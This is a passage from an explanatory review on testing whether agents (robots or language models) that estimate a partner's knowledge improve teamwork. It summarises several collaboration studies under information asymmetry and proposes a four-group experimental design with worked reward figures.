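| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Showing people where treasure was likely is the closest of these to teaching them about the reward, but it didn't help them find significantly more treasure than giving no justification. Showing them how the paths' results compared did, probably because it persuaded more people to follow good advice. People who followed more of the advice generally found more treasure, with a correlation of 0.77. Luebbers and colleagues warn that such persuasion could make people perform worse if the advice were bad.

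The system also didn't use players' moves to infer what they expected. To test whether the timing rule improves performance, the researchers would need to give another group the same kind of justification equally often, but at random times.

### Giving language models different information

Researchers can control the information a language model has about a task more easily than the information a person has. Several recent experiments do this by giving each model only some of the relevant facts.

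In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), models have to put objects in the right bins, but neither partner knows all the rules about where objects can go. The researchers compare four versions of the task:

- the models can offer information but can't ask for it;
- they can ask questions, and share rules only in reply;
- they can do both;
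- they can't exchange information at all, so they sometimes have to guess.

This comparison can measure how much communication helps when partners have different gaps in their knowledge. It doesn't isolate the value of estimating those gaps, because a model that sends every rule it has could succeed without inferring which ones its partner lacks.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses a task closer to the corridor. A team has to choose the best of several options from a table of ratings, and each model initially sees only part of the table. For example, one model might know the safety rating of option A while its teammate doesn't. A model could then make a choice that is sensible given its own information but wrong for the team, like a partner who knows only about the 10.

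The researchers control which ratings each model receives and whether it is told which teammate has a missing rating. Comparing teams that are told with teams that aren't would show how much worse teams perform when they have to infer which teammate lacks a rating. The environment scores each model's private answer as well as its messages, so researchers can also check whether a teammate used the information it received.

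*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) includes a task in which two workers and a leader divide up jobs. Each has a different efficiency at each job, and the team's reward is the sum of the efficiencies for the jobs they are assigned. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how much reward a bad assignment loses. For example, if two workers are free and one has an efficiency of 9 at a job while the other has 5, choosing the second lowers the team's reward by 4.

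All three tasks could be used to test a model that estimates its partner's knowledge. The test would need a comparison model that communicates in the same way but doesn't use such an estimate.

### Isolating the value of the estimate

Researchers could test whether estimating a partner's knowledge improves the team's performance by comparing four groups. The agent would have the same messages available in every group, but it would send them based on its estimate in the first, at random in the second, always in the third and never in the fourth.

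The corridor example shows why all four groups are useful. Suppose the four knowledge states are equally common, and the agent can announce the reward of 100 once, after the partner's first step, for a penalty of 40. Every partner understands the announcement. With the simplified payoffs used earlier, the groups would earn the following averages.

| When the agent announces the 100 | Share of games with an announcement | Average reward after the penalty |
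|---|---|---|
| when its estimate makes this worthwhile | 40% | 76.1 |
| at random, equally often | 40% | 63.8 |
| always | 100% | 60.0 |
| never | 0% | 66.3 |

The group that uses the estimate earns 9.9 more than the group that says nothing. In a real experiment, this difference alone wouldn't show whether the estimate helped or whether any announcement would have. The random group is needed to tell these explanations apart. Here it earns less than the silent group, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing the right partners to inform. The value of that choice is 12.4, the difference between the group that uses the estimate and the random group.

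The group that always gets the message shows whether the agent needs an estimate. If the penalty for speaking were only 10, the best policy would be to inform every partner, and the estimate would add nothing. An experiment therefore has to count the time and attention that messages take, or it will tend to favour telling every partner everything.

In a longer game, the random messages should also come at similar stages to those in the estimate group. The researchers could match each player in the random group with one in the estimate group and send both the same messages on the same turns. The player in the random group would then receive messages chosen to suit what the other player knows.

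For the Sudoku game, the researchers would also have to separate the effect of estimating a player's knowledge from the effect of detecting mistakes. They could add a group in which the robot explains the relevant rule whenever a player is about to make the game impossible to finish, without estimating whether the player knows the rule. This group would closely resemble the version with reasons in the RARE study. If the estimate is useful, a robot that uses it should do better than this simpler one, for example by explaining a rule before a player makes a mistake or by not repeating rules the player already knows.

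The study would need players with real gaps in their knowledge and far more than ten people per group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of games completed from 60% to 80%, the researchers would need about 80 people in each of the two groups they were comparing.

Language models could play thousands of games first to help researchers find tasks where the estimate makes a measurable difference. But a person concentrating on the next block may not hear what the robot says, whereas a model always receives a message placed in its input.
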